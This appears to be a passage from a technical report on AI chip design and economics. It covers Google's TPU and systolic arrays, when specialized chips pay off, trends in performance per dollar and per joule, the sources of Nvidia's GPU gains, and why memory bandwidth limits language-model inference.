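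Memory also mattered. AlexNet had 60 million weights, about 180 times as many as the largest CNAPS system could train. It still did not fit in one card's 3 gigabytes of memory, so the team split it between two cards and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers. ImageNet supplied the large set of labelled examples that researchers in the 1990s had lacked.

### Why Google built its own chip

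Google's engineers had discussed special hardware since 2006, but the few programs that could use it ran almost for free on spare capacity in the company's data centers. They changed their minds in 2013, after a projection showed that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centers to run the neural networks that recognize speech. Jouppi and colleagues set out to build an inference chip with ten times the cost-performance of a GPU. They designed, built and deployed it in 15 months, while Google kept buying GPUs for training.

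The center of the chip is its systolic array. *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017) describes each cell in such an array as a multiply-accumulate unit with a little extra logic to store data and pass it on. Each cell works in step with its neighbours.

The single neuron followed earlier used one column of such an array. With two columns, the cells also pass inputs sideways and reuse them. Suppose a two-by-two array multiplies these matrices:

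- Inputs X: first row 1, 2; second row 3, 4
- Weights W: first row 5, 6; second row 7, 8

Each cell holds the weight at the same position in W. Inputs enter from the left and move right, while sums move down. The bottom row receives its inputs one cycle late so that each input meets the correct sum.

1. In cycle 1, the cell with weight 5 receives the input 1. It sends the product, 5, down and the input to the right.
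2. In cycle 2, the same cell receives 3 and sends 15 down. The cell with weight 6 receives the 1 and sends 6 down. The cell with weight 7 receives 2, adds 14 to the 5 from above and outputs 19.
3. In cycle 3, the cell with weight 6 receives the 3 and sends 18 down. The cell with weight 7 receives 4, adds 28 to 15 and outputs 43. The cell with weight 8 receives the 2, adds 16 to 6 and outputs 22.
4. In cycle 4, the cell with weight 8 receives the 4, adds 32 to 18 and outputs 50.

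The result has 19 and 22 in its first row and 43 and 50 in its second. The array read each of the eight original numbers from memory once. A program that fetched both numbers for each of the eight multiplications would have needed 16 reads.

The saving grows with the size of the matrices. The product of two n-by-n matrices has n² entries, and each takes n multiplications. Fetching two numbers for every multiplication requires 2n³ reads. An n-by-n systolic array reads each of the n² weights and n² inputs once, which cuts the reads by a factor of n. With n = 256, that means about 131,000 reads instead of 33.6 million. CPUs and GPUs also avoid many of those 33.6 million reads by keeping numbers in caches and registers, so the real advantage is smaller than 256-fold.

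### One layer on the first TPU

The first TPU ran a layer as follows:

1. The host server sends the inputs, which go into a 24-megabyte buffer on the chip.
2. The chip reads a block of 256 by 256 weights from its off-chip memory and moves it into the array. This takes 256 cycles, but each cell has room for a spare weight, so the next block can load while the current one is in use.
3. The inputs cross the array as a diagonal wave, and each cycle produces 256 sums.
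4. Accumulators below the array store the sums in 32 bits. If the layer has more than 256 inputs per neuron, they add up the results from several blocks.
5. Another circuit applies the nonlinear function and returns the results to the buffer, ready for the next layer.

The chip's peak was 92 trillion operations per second, but Google's own networks ran at between 2.8 and 86 trillion, mostly because the array had to wait for weights.

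Jouppi and colleagues modelled a larger array, with 512 by 512 cells, and found that it was slightly slower on average than the 256-wide one. One of their networks used 600 by 600 matrices. The 256-wide array covers such a matrix in nine blocks and takes 18 microseconds. The 512-wide array needs only four blocks, but each takes four times as long and much of their combined area is empty, so the total is 32 microseconds.

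### What Google measured

Google compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU, using six networks that represented 95% of the inference work in its data centers. The figures below show the TPU's advantage. Speeds are per chip, and energy figures are for whole servers, with and without the power drawn by the host. The lower end of each energy range is the unweighted geometric mean over the six networks, and the upper end is an average weighted by how much Google used each network.

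| Measure | Compared with the CPU | Compared with the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, plain average | 14.5 times | 13.2 times |
| Speed, weighted by use | 29.2 times | 15.3 times |
| Performance per watt, with host | 17 to 34 times | 14 to 16 times |
| Performance per watt, without host | 41 to 83 times | 25 to 29 times |

Speedups varied widely around these averages. One image network ran 71 times as fast on the TPU as on the CPU, while one language network ran only 1.2 times as fast, and no faster than it ran on the GPU.

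Several conditions favored the TPU. It used 8-bit integers, while all the CPU results used floating-point numbers. Google had also run one network in 8 bits on the CPU, which made it about 3.5 times as fast, but left that result out of the comparison. If all six networks had sped up as much, the TPU's advantage of 41 to 83 times in performance per watt would have shrunk to 12 to 24 times.

Response time also mattered. Google's developers wanted answers within 7 milliseconds for one of the most heavily used networks, which left little time to collect requests into large batches. Under that limit, the CPU reached 42% of its maximum throughput, the GPU 37% and the TPU 80%. Google's services did need fast responses, but a user processing stored images overnight would have seen a smaller gap between the chips.

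The comparison also covered only servers available in early 2015. Nvidia's later P40 could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about half the TPU's peak, but it was rated at 250 watts, compared with the TPU's 75. Google did not publish prices, so the comparison had to use performance per watt instead of performance per dollar. Even allowing for these limits, a small team's first design was roughly ten times as energy-efficient as the CPU.

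### Where the gain came from

The next TPU, introduced in 2017, shows how differently a tensor processor uses its silicon. The table compares the whole chip with one core of an Intel Skylake CPU.

| Use of chip area | Skylake CPU core | Second TPU |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 21% | 39% |
| Cache or other memory | 33% | 44% |
| Memory management | 12% | Not listed separately |
| Control | 30% | 2% |
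| Connections off the chip | Not listed separately | 15% |
| Other | 4% | Not listed separately |

Smaller arithmetic units explain more of the gain than removing control logic, which less than doubles the share of area used for arithmetic. The first TPU had about 25 times as many multiply-accumulate units as the K80 processor, partly because 8-bit integer multipliers take much less area than 32-bit floating-point ones. Its systolic array also saved energy by reading the buffer less often.

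GPU designers soon adopted part of this approach. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, small units for multiplying matrices, to its Volta GPUs. *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019) describes their basic operation as multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices with 16-bit inputs, which takes 64 multiply-accumulates, in one cycle. The V100, a Volta chip, had 640 tensor cores and could do 40,960 multiply-accumulates per cycle, compared with 65,536 at lower precision on the first TPU. The V100 could still run graphics and scientific programs.

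### When a special chip pays

In a 2019 brief, Thompson and Spanuth list four properties that make a calculation suitable for a specialized chip. It should be easy to run in parallel, have a stable and regular pattern, need few memory accesses for the amount of arithmetic, and tolerate low precision. Neural networks largely fit this description, although generating text one token at a time requires many memory accesses relative to the arithmetic.

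Even for a suitable calculation, a chip needs enough users to cover its fixed cost. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that cost at about $80 million with the latest manufacturing technology in 2018, or $30 million with an older one.

Their model compares one special chip with a series of general-purpose chips that costs the same over T years. The special chip starts out s times as fast and stays at that speed, while its rivals improve continuously at a rate r. It does more work in total over the period if:

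s > (eʳᵀ − 1) / (rT)

Suppose a specialized chip costs as much as ten years' worth of CPUs. If CPU performance per dollar improves by 48% a year, as it did in 2000–2004, the specialized chip has to start out at least 12.6 times as fast as a CPU to be worth buying. At 8% a year, the rate for 2008–2013, it only has to start out 1.5 times as fast.

Thompson turned the model into the number of chips a company has to make before the investment pays off:

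| Speed-up over a CPU | CPUs improve by 48% a year | CPUs improve by 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1,000,000 chips | 81,000 chips |
| 10 times | 167,000 chips | 27,000 chips |
| 100 times | 83,000 chips | 15,000 chips |

The slowdown reduces the required volume most for designs with modest speed-ups, by a factor of 12 for a twofold speed-up but only about 6 for a hundredfold one. A large cloud company can use 27,000 chips itself, so it doesn't have to find outside customers, as Adaptive Solutions had to.

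Rewriting software for a new chip adds to the cost. The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending* reports that Thompson and Spanuth estimated this at $11 per line of code. Google's six networks were each 100 to 1,500 lines long, so at that rate moving one would cost at most about $16,500. Moving a program with 10 million lines would cost $110 million, more than the chip.

### Who stays on the CPU

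Thompson and Spanuth expect some users to remain in a "slow lane" of general-purpose chips. Some run programs, such as databases, that would gain little from a special design. Others, such as climate modellers, could benefit but are too small a market. Many small users may together need enough chips to justify a special design but have no way to order them jointly. Cloud companies can reduce this coordination problem by renting out GPUs and TPUs, but renting doesn't help users whose programs run poorly on them.

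They also predict that CPU improvement will slow further. As users switch to specialized chips, CPU makers have less revenue to spend on the next generation, which gives more users a reason to switch. Manufacturing costs add to the pressure. A new chip factory cost about $7 billion in 2017, and the number of companies with leading-edge factories had fallen from 25 in 2002–2003 to four by 2014–2016.

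The history of AI chips complicates this prediction. Thompson and Spanuth assumed that specialized chips would be replaced less often and made with older technology, so they would do little to finance new factories. But Peake lists a new Nvidia GPU generation every one or two years since 2016, many of them made with advanced processes. CPU makers can use the same processes, so AI spending may pay for some of the manufacturing improvements they need. Those improvements do less to address the other cause of the slowdown, because they cannot make sequential programs run in parallel.

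## How fast has AI hardware improved, and how much came from architecture?

The basic technology of computing has changed several times, from gears to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) tracks the price of computation through these changes, using data on 253 devices and starting from a clerk doing sums by hand. Adjusted for inflation, a computation in 2006 cost about one seven-trillionth of what it had cost in 1850.

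### From relays to microprocessors

Nordhaus reports logarithmic growth rates. A rate r corresponds to a yearly gain of eʳ − 1, so his 45.1% for 1945–1955 means a dollar bought 57% more computing each year. The table lists the converted rates and the main technology of each period.

| Period | Main technology | Yearly gain in computing per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | Hand calculation, mechanical calculators, relays | 0.6% | 115 years |
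| 1945–1955 | Vacuum tubes | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | Tubes, then transistors | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | Transistors | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | Transistors, then microprocessors | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | Microprocessors | 110% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | Microprocessors | 84% | 1.1 years |

The sharpest break came around 1944, as electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. Fast progress therefore started two decades before Gordon Moore described the trend in transistor counts. The next change, from tubes to transistors, didn't speed it up. A forecast that extended the 1945–1955 trend for another decade would have been nearly right without accounting for transistors. Progress slowed in the 1960s and 1970s for reasons Nordhaus could not establish.

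Because these machines did such different work, Nordhaus chained several measures together. He used the speed of addition for early calculators, formulas that included memory and calculation time for postwar computers, and test programs for modern ones. As a check, a colleague timed a Dell PC on 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. In that test, the PC was 470 billion times as fast as a clerk, close to the 410 billion in the index. The data before 1945 are much weaker, and another of Nordhaus's methods gives gains of around 3% a year for that period.

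In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended the record and accounted for new kinds of chips and cloud computing. They found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly and that the decline has slowed only since the mid-2010s.

Energy efficiency improved at a similar pace. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time*, divided each computer's speed at full load by its measured power draw. Computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, or 56% a year and about a trillionfold in all. Doubling took 1.35 years in the tube era and 1.49 years for PCs. Efficiency jumped with the switch to transistors, because a transistor logic gate drew about a tenth as much power as a tube one, but then improved more slowly.

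### The speed and efficiency of AI chips

Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a database of more than 180 AI chips, with figures mostly from the manufacturers' datasheets. Rahman (2024) used these data in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* to estimate that peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic has risen by 36% a year. Su and colleagues (2017), cited in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found a similar doubling time of 2.4 years for GPUs between 2006 and 2017.

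The energy efficiency of leading AI hardware has risen by about 40% a year, according to Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Koomey and colleagues found a faster rate of 56% a year for earlier computers. GPUs in general have improved more slowly. Sun and colleagues (2019) examined over 4,000 GPU models and found that operations per joule doubled every three to four years.

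Nvidia's H100, its main AI chip of 2022, performs up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, not much more than the 1.2 trillion 8-bit operations per joule of Google's first TPU. Comparing chips at one precision avoids such mismatches, but it also leaves out the gain from lower precision for anyone whose network works with fewer bits.

### What a dollar of chips buys

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At 49%, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. The estimate covers 24 kinds of chip and gives more weight to those on which buyers spent more. For each quarter, the formula is:

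performance per dollar = Σ (TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) / Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

The sums are over every type of chip i sold in the quarter. TPP, or Total Processing Performance, is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Halving the bits while doubling the operations per second therefore leaves TPP unchanged. For example, a chip that does 10 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second has the same TPP as one that does 20 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second.

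The average score can rise quickly even when individual chips barely change in price. Epoch's scores set an H100 at its 2025 price equal to 1. In the third quarter of 2024, the H100 and the closely related H200 accounted for 71% of spending, and the average score was 1.03. A year later, the GB200 and GB300, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, accounted for 72% of spending, and the average was 2.27. The score of the H100 line rose only from 0.90 to 0.99.

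Performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. The overall growth rate also depends on how it is calculated. Epoch's fitted line through all 12 quarters gives 49% a year, while comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40%. Three years of data with one large change of generation are weak evidence for a long-run rate.

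A longer comparison gives some support. In constant 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times the launch price of Nvidia's P100 of 2016, but it has roughly 200 times the performance. Dividing 200 by 5.5 gives about 36, and Epoch, working from unrounded figures, puts the gain in performance per dollar at 37-fold. Buyers started receiving the GB300 in 2025, so the gain took about nine years:

37^(1/9) ≈ 1.49

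That is again 49% a year, though a comparison of two chips depends heavily on the choice of chips. Over the same nine years, the price of a leading chip rose by about 21% a year. Developers could get far more computing per dollar, but only by buying much more expensive chips.

### Why an earlier estimate was lower

Epoch's previous figure was much lower, at around 30% a year (Rahman, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, 2024). The methods behind the two figures differ in several ways.

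| | Earlier estimate | Estimate since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Leading data-center GPUs at launch | All tracked chips with price data, weighted by spending |
| Price | GPU plus its share of an eight-GPU server | Chip or module only |
| Inflation measure | Producer prices in the data industry | Consumer prices |

Timing probably explains some of the gap. Rahman published in October 2024, just as Blackwell began to reach buyers in volume, so his data largely missed the jump that dominates the newer series. Inflation explains less of the gap, since the newer estimate would still be 45% a year without adjusting for it.

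Epoch AI included server costs to cover the hardware that connects the GPUs and everything else in the server. Including them lowers the growth rate if the prices of those parts rise faster than chip prices, and raises it if they rise more slowly. Nordhaus had a similar problem with PCs. In 2005 an $809 Dell contained a $218 Intel processor, and most of the difference paid for things other than computing.

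### Why custom chips look cheap

In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e scored 5.88 on Epoch AI's price-performance scale and Amazon's Trainium2 scored 4.38, compared with 2.33 for Nvidia's GB300. The prices behind these scores aren't comparable, so the gap doesn't show that tensor processors offer more than twice as much for the money as GPUs. Google and Amazon designed their chips for their own data centers, so Epoch values them at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. The price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's relatively high margin.

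A chip's score is inversely proportional to its price. If Nvidia's margin makes up 60% of the GB300's price, valuing the chip at cost would raise its score from 2.33 to about 5.8, about the same as the TPU's. The gap therefore shows that a company can save a lot by designing its own chips, but it isn't evidence of a better architecture. A customer renting a TPU from Google also pays Google's margin, which these data exclude.

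Policy can also affect the average. Nvidia's H20, a reduced version of its chips that met US export rules for China, scored only about 0.32 but accounted for roughly a tenth of spending in late 2024.

All these figures use peak speeds. Real programs often speed up by less, partly because memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. The series also leaves out Groq, Cerebras, Intel's Gaudi and several others, so it measures progress within the dominant designs and can't show whether an unusual design is better.

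Better chips account for only part of the growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the total performance of chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. Performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, which accounts for about 44% of that growth on a logarithmic scale, and higher spending accounts for the rest.

### A thousandfold gain, taken apart

In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Bill Dally (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, broke down the gains in the company's GPUs by comparing its own peak figures. The K20X of 2012 could do 3.94 trillion operations per second and the H100 4,000 trillion, about a thousand times as many. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the comparison to the Blackwell B200, at 20,000 trillion.

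| Source | K20X to H100 | Share of that gain | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 times | 40% | 32 times |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 times | 37% | 12.5 times |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 times | 13% | 3 times |
| Sparsity | 2 times | 10% | 2 times |
| Die size | Not listed | Not listed | 2 times |
| All together | 1,000 times | 100% | 4,800 times |

The factors multiply, so the shares use logarithms. For number formats, the share is ln 16 / ln 1,000, or 40%.

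The K20X worked with 32-bit floating-point numbers and the H100 with 8-bit ones. A fourfold cut in bits can bring a 16-fold gain because a multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. The energy figures Dally takes from Horowitz fit this, since a 32-bit integer multiplication uses 3.1 picojoules and an 8-bit one uses 0.2.

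Complex instructions do more arithmetic for the same energy overhead. In Dally's example, fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its inputs takes 30 picojoules. A single 16-bit multiply-accumulate takes 1.5 picojoules, so overhead accounts for 95% of the energy. A tensor-core instruction uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic with the same 30 picojoules of overhead, which reduces the overhead to about 21% of the total, or 16% for the 8-bit version.

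Sparsity means skipping weights that are zero. Since 2020, Nvidia's chips have been able to double their peak speed if two weights in every group of four are zero, but developers have to prune the network to that pattern first. For developers who need 16-bit precision, the H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations per second without sparsity, which makes it about 250 times as fast as the K20X rather than a thousand times.

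Rahman treats new number formats and tensor cores as improvements on top of his trend of 36% a year. These additions explain why Dally's figures grow so much faster than Epoch's. At 36% a year, speed would have risen only about 22-fold in the ten years between the K20X and the H100.

Dally's factor for manufacturing looks low. Merritt writes in *Heeding Huang's Law*, on Nvidia's blog, that progress now relies on engineers' ingenuity, whereas it once relied on "the physics of ever smaller, faster chips." Yet the H100 has 80 billion transistors, about 11 times the K20X's 7.1 billion, and its clock is about 2.5 times as fast. Crediting manufacturing with both increases would give it a factor of about 28 and leave about 36 for number formats, instructions and sparsity together. The split depends on how the gains are counted, because smaller multipliers and more transistors both let designers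 fit more arithmetic units on a chip.

### Which gains can recur

Performance increased fivefold from the H100 to the B200 in 2024. Number formats contributed a factor of two, a larger die another factor of two, and manufacturing a factor of 1.2. Instructions and sparsity contributed no further gains.

Precision has halved three times in 12 years, from 32 bits to 16, 8 and then 4. Only two halvings remain, to 2 bits and then 1. If each doubles the speed, as the last one did, together they can add at most a factor of four, and only for networks that still work well with such coarse numbers. Better formats can make each bit more useful. Dally calculates that a 4-bit integer can be off by up to 33%, and a 4-bit logarithmic format by up to 9%. Designers can also give each small group of numbers its own scale, which makes very low precision more practical but doesn't create more halvings.

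Complex instructions can save little more energy. If overhead is 16% of the energy, removing all of it would make the chip only 1.19 times as efficient. Another doubling from sparsity would require networks in which three weights out of four are zero. Nvidia got its larger die by joining two chips. Joining more would increase speed, but each chip adds cost and power, so there would be little gain per dollar or per joule. According to Dally, speed rose 5,000-fold from the K20X to the B200 and energy efficiency 1,250-fold, so the newer chip draws about four times the power.

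Dally expects better sparsity, number formats and data movement to make hardware another ten times as efficient. Nvidia's researchers have built a test chip that reaches 95.6 trillion operations per joule, compared with the 9 trillion he lists for the H100. But the test chip uses 4-bit numbers, has an area of only 0.15 square millimeters, and reaches that figure at its lowest voltage, where it runs slowly. A full-sized product would also use energy to move data in and out.

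### The accelerator wall

If specialized chips gain mostly from extra transistors, they will slow down when transistors do. Fuchs and Wentzlaff, in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), tested this idea by separating the two kinds of gain. They collected datasheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs and used them to model what a chip's size, manufacturing process, clock and power budget should allow. They then divided each chip's measured improvement by the improvement the model predicted:

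specialization return = total gain / gain from physical resources

Bitcoin mining chips all compute the same fixed function, so they are a clear example of how gains divide between better transistors and better design. Their speed per square millimeter rose 510-fold in a few years. Better transistors explain a factor of 307, which leaves a factor of about 1.7 for better design.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff found much the same in other mature fields. The fastest video-decoding chip was 64 times as fast as the slowest, but it got less performance from its physical resources. In a comparison of 24 games, frame rates rose about 16-fold over several generations of GPUs, but design contributed a factor of only 1.0 to 1.6.

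The big gains from design came when an application moved to a new kind of chip. The best Bitcoin chips were about 600,000 times as fast per unit of area as a CPU. Custom chips improved 600-fold over time, so the first one must already have been about 1,000 times as fast as the CPU by the same measure. After that one-time jump, progress depended mainly on better transistors.

A post on Computer Architecture Today, a SIGARCH blog, gives two reasons for such diminishing returns. A fixed calculation offers few ways to improve a reasonable first design. Adding parallel units can make a chip faster, but each unit needs additional transistors, and power eventually limits how many can run at once.

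Neural networks were an exception. On FPGAs, chips whose circuits a customer can reconfigure, later designs ran AlexNet up to 24 times as fast as the earliest, and design improvements contributed a factor of up to six. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attributed this to the field being young and expected the gains from design to level off. They projected that the final generation of transistors, which they took to be 5 nanometers, would speed up neural networks on FPGAs by only a further factor of 2.1 to 3.4.

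### Nvidia's chips as a test

GPUs aren't FPGAs, so GPU data can't directly test that projection, but it can show whether the broader pattern holds. The table shows Dally's speeds, converted to 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity and divided by Nvidia's transistor counts.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Billion transistors | Speed per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 21 | 15.3 | 1.4 |
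| V100 (2017) | 125 | 21.1 | 5.9 |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 54.2 | 5.8 |
| H100 (2022) | 1,000 | 80 | 12.5 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,500 | 208 | 12.0 |

Tensor cores, which arrived with the V100, raised speed per transistor about 4.2-fold in one generation. Speed per transistor only doubled over the next seven years, while transistor count grew tenfold. Part of that doubling came from the H100's faster clock, and the B200 did not improve speed per transistor. This is close to the pattern Fuchs and Wentzlaff described, in which a new design brings one large jump and later growth depends on transistors.

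They also expected energy efficiency to improve more slowly than speed. The B200 is 20 times as fast as the V100 on this measure but draws about 1,000 watts instead of 300, so it is only six times as efficient. Efficiency therefore improved by 29% a year between the two chips, well below Epoch's longer-term trend of 40%.

The wall has stayed further away than the study suggested, for two reasons. First, manufacturers moved beyond 5 nanometers, and Nvidia put more transistors in each processor by joining dies. Second, lower precision continued to raise performance. With 4-bit numbers and sparsity, the B200's peak is eight times its 16-bit figure, which counts as a large return from specialization under the study's method.

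The tensor-core jump also raises the long-term trend in performance per dollar, because the trend starts with the P100, which came just before the jump. Dividing the 37-fold gain from the P100 to the GB300 by the jump's factor of 4.2 leaves a gain of about ninefold over nine years, or 27% a year instead of 49%.

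## Why does memory limit AI chips more than arithmetic?

A chip reaches its peak speed only while memory supplies numbers as fast as the arithmetic units can use them. When a language model generates text, those units spend most of their time waiting for data. Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed over most of the past few decades, and the energy needed to move data makes it hard for bandwidth to catch up.

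### The energy cost of fetching a number

Horowitz's 2014 figures describe chips made with a 45-nanometer process. The memory figures are for reading 64 bits.

| Operation | Energy in picojoules |
|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 |
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 |
| Read from the first-level cache | 10 |
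| Read from the second-level cache | 20 |
| Read from the third-level cache | 100 |
| Read from off-chip DRAM | 1,300–2,600 |

A 16-bit weight takes up a quarter of a 64-bit DRAM read, so fetching it uses 325 to 650 picojoules, about 300 to 600 times the energy of multiplying it.

Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google updated these figures in 2021 for a 7-nanometer process. McLellan's *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs* (2021) reports that energy use improved 2.6-fold on average. SRAM reads improved only 1.3- to 2.4-fold, and sending data along a wire improved less than twofold. DRAM access improved 6.3-fold, mainly because of HBM. If multiplication improved by the average factor, fetching a 16-bit weight from DRAM would still take 120 to 250 times as much energy as multiplying it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives about 5 picojoules per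 bit for DRAM access and 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation, so fetching the weight would take about 530 times as much energy as the operation.

Designers can't solve the memory problem with bandwidth alone, because reading from DRAM takes 5 picojoules per bit. Nvidia's H100 can do about 500 trillion 16-bit multiply-accumulates per second. If each one needed a new weight from DRAM, the memory traffic would draw about 40,000 watts, but the whole chip is rated at 700 watts.

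The chip therefore has to use each weight many times after fetching it. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) reports that the TPU's systolic array reuses data more than 100 times, which cuts the energy overhead of each calculation more than tenfold. But this reuse works only when many inputs need the same weight at about the same time.

### The roofline model

The roofline model, which Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson introduced in 2009, estimates how much reuse a chip needs. Suppose a job takes F operations and moves Q bytes. On a chip with a peak of P operations per second and a bandwidth of B bytes per second, the arithmetic takes F/P seconds and the data transfer takes Q/B. The two overlap, so the slower one determines the total time:

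T = max(F/P, Q/B)

Dividing F by T gives the attainable speed. With arithmetic intensity I = F/Q, it is:

speed = min(P, B × I)

On a graph of speed against intensity, speed rises in a straight line until I = P/B, then stays flat. Jobs below that intensity are memory-bound, so faster arithmetic units don't help them, while jobs above it are compute-bound.

An H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and move 3.35 trillion bytes per second to or from memory, so it must perform about 300 operations per byte to reach its peak speed. Google's first TPU needed about 2,700, which explains why its array so often had to wait for weights.

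### Prefill, decode and the key-value cache

During prefill, the chip does 2n operations per weight for a prompt of n tokens. Each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so the intensity is about n operations per byte, and a prompt of more than about 300 tokens can keep an H100's arithmetic units busy. Decode for one user has an intensity of only about one operation per byte.

In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran two models on an Intel server CPU: BERT-Base, which processes all its tokens together, and GPT-2, which generates them one at a time. The models are about the same size and need about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took much longer because it moved far more data.

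Decode also has to read the key-value cache. In each layer, the model calculates two lists of numbers for every token, called its key and its value. To process a new token, the model compares it with the keys of all earlier tokens and uses the results to decide how much weight to give each value. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the system stores them instead of recalculating them each time. Patel and Singh give the size of the cache at 16 bits as:

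bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

For each token, the cache stores a key and a value for every key-value head in every layer. A head is one of several sets of attention calculations that run in parallel. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads, and each key or value contains 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, every token adds 131,072 bytes to the cache. A conversation of 4,096 tokens takes up 0.54 gigabytes. At 131,072 tokens, the cache reaches 17.2 gigabytes, which is more than the model's weights take up.

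### One user on one chip

A model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits occupies 16 gigabytes. To produce one token, the chip has to read all of them, so an H100 can produce at most:

3.35 trillion / 16 billion ≈ 209 tokens per second

Each token takes about 16 billion operations, two for every weight. At 209 tokens per second, that is 3.35 trillion operations per second, or about 0.3% of the chip's peak. By the 2023 energy estimates, reading the weights takes 0.64 joules per token, and the arithmetic takes 0.0024 joules.

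The cache lowers the limit to 203 tokens per second with 4,096 tokens of context, and to 101 tokens per second with 131,072 tokens. Prefill is much faster. At its peak speed, an H100 could process a 4,096-token prompt in about 0.07 seconds, but it would need about 20 seconds to generate an answer of the same length.

Nvidia's 2026 Rubin GPU can perform up to 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Wccftech. Tom's Hardware gives its memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second.

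| | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 1,000 trillion | 4,000 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| Operations per byte needed to reach the peak | 300 | 180 |
| Most tokens per second for one user | 209 | 1,375 |
| Share of peak arithmetic used | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Nvidia's totals for a data center with 40,000 of these GPUs imply 20 terabytes per second, which would lower the limit to 1,250 tokens.

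Real systems can fall well short of these limits. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, ran three models of this size for a single user with the PyTorch library. With 2,048 tokens of context, Llama 3.1 8B reached 30% of the bandwidth limit on an H100, or about 62 tokens per second. On an L4, a cheaper GPU with 300 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, the same model reached 78% of the limit, or about 14 tokens per second. The H100 had 11 times the bandwidth but was only about four times as fast.

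Chen attributes the gap to the time the CPU takes to launch each of the many small programs that make up a decoding step. When he recorded the sequence of launches once and replayed it, another model ran 26% faster on the H100 and 3% faster on the L4. This confirms that launch delays matter more on the faster chip, but they explain only part of the gap, because even then the H100 reached only about a third of its bandwidth limit. Commercial serving software already uses this technique and others. The roofline gives an upper limit on speed, so a buyer who treats it as a forecast may overestimate the gain from faster memory.

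### Many users at once

Decoding for many users at once increases the number of operations per byte of weights read, and on an H100 multiplying by the weights becomes compute-bound at about 300 users. Batching doesn't do this for the cache, because each user has a different conversation. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains that the chip has to reread every user's cache at each step, so attention stays memory-bound at any batch size. In Llama 3 8B, four query heads share each cached number, which gives about 4 operations per byte regardless of the number of users.

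The memory traffic for one decoding step is the weights plus one cache per user, as *Coverage-Verified Sparse Attention* (2026) sets out. If the weights take up W bytes, each cache takes up K bytes and there are u users, the most tokens the chip can produce per second is:

u × B / (W + u × K)

The table shows this for the 8-billion-parameter model on an H100, with 4,096 tokens of context per user. The last column includes only the arithmetic done with the weights.

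| Users | Data read per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5 GB | 203 | 203 | 0.3% |
| 16 | 24.6 GB | 136 | 2,180 | 3.5% |
| 64 | 50.4 GB | 67 | 4,260 | 6.8% |
| 119 | 79.9 GB | 42 | 4,990 | 8.0% |

The table stops at 119 users because their caches and the weights fill the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. In practice the limit is lower, since the system also needs working space. Batching raises total output about 25-fold, which makes each token much cheaper, but the chip runs out of memory long before it reaches its arithmetic limit. If the caches took up no space or bandwidth, the same 119 users could receive about 24,900 tokens per second in total.

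Short conversations come closer to the compute limit than long ones. Larger batches also slow each user's response, so a service that has to answer quickly can't always use the largest batch that fits in memory.

### How fast memory has improved

Gholami and colleagues trace the term "memory wall" to a 1995 argument by William Wulf and Sally McKee. Suppose a processor does one operation per cycle and finds 80% of its data in the cache. If fetching the other 20% from DRAM takes more than five cycles per request, those fetches take more than one cycle per operation on average, and making the processor faster doesn't help.

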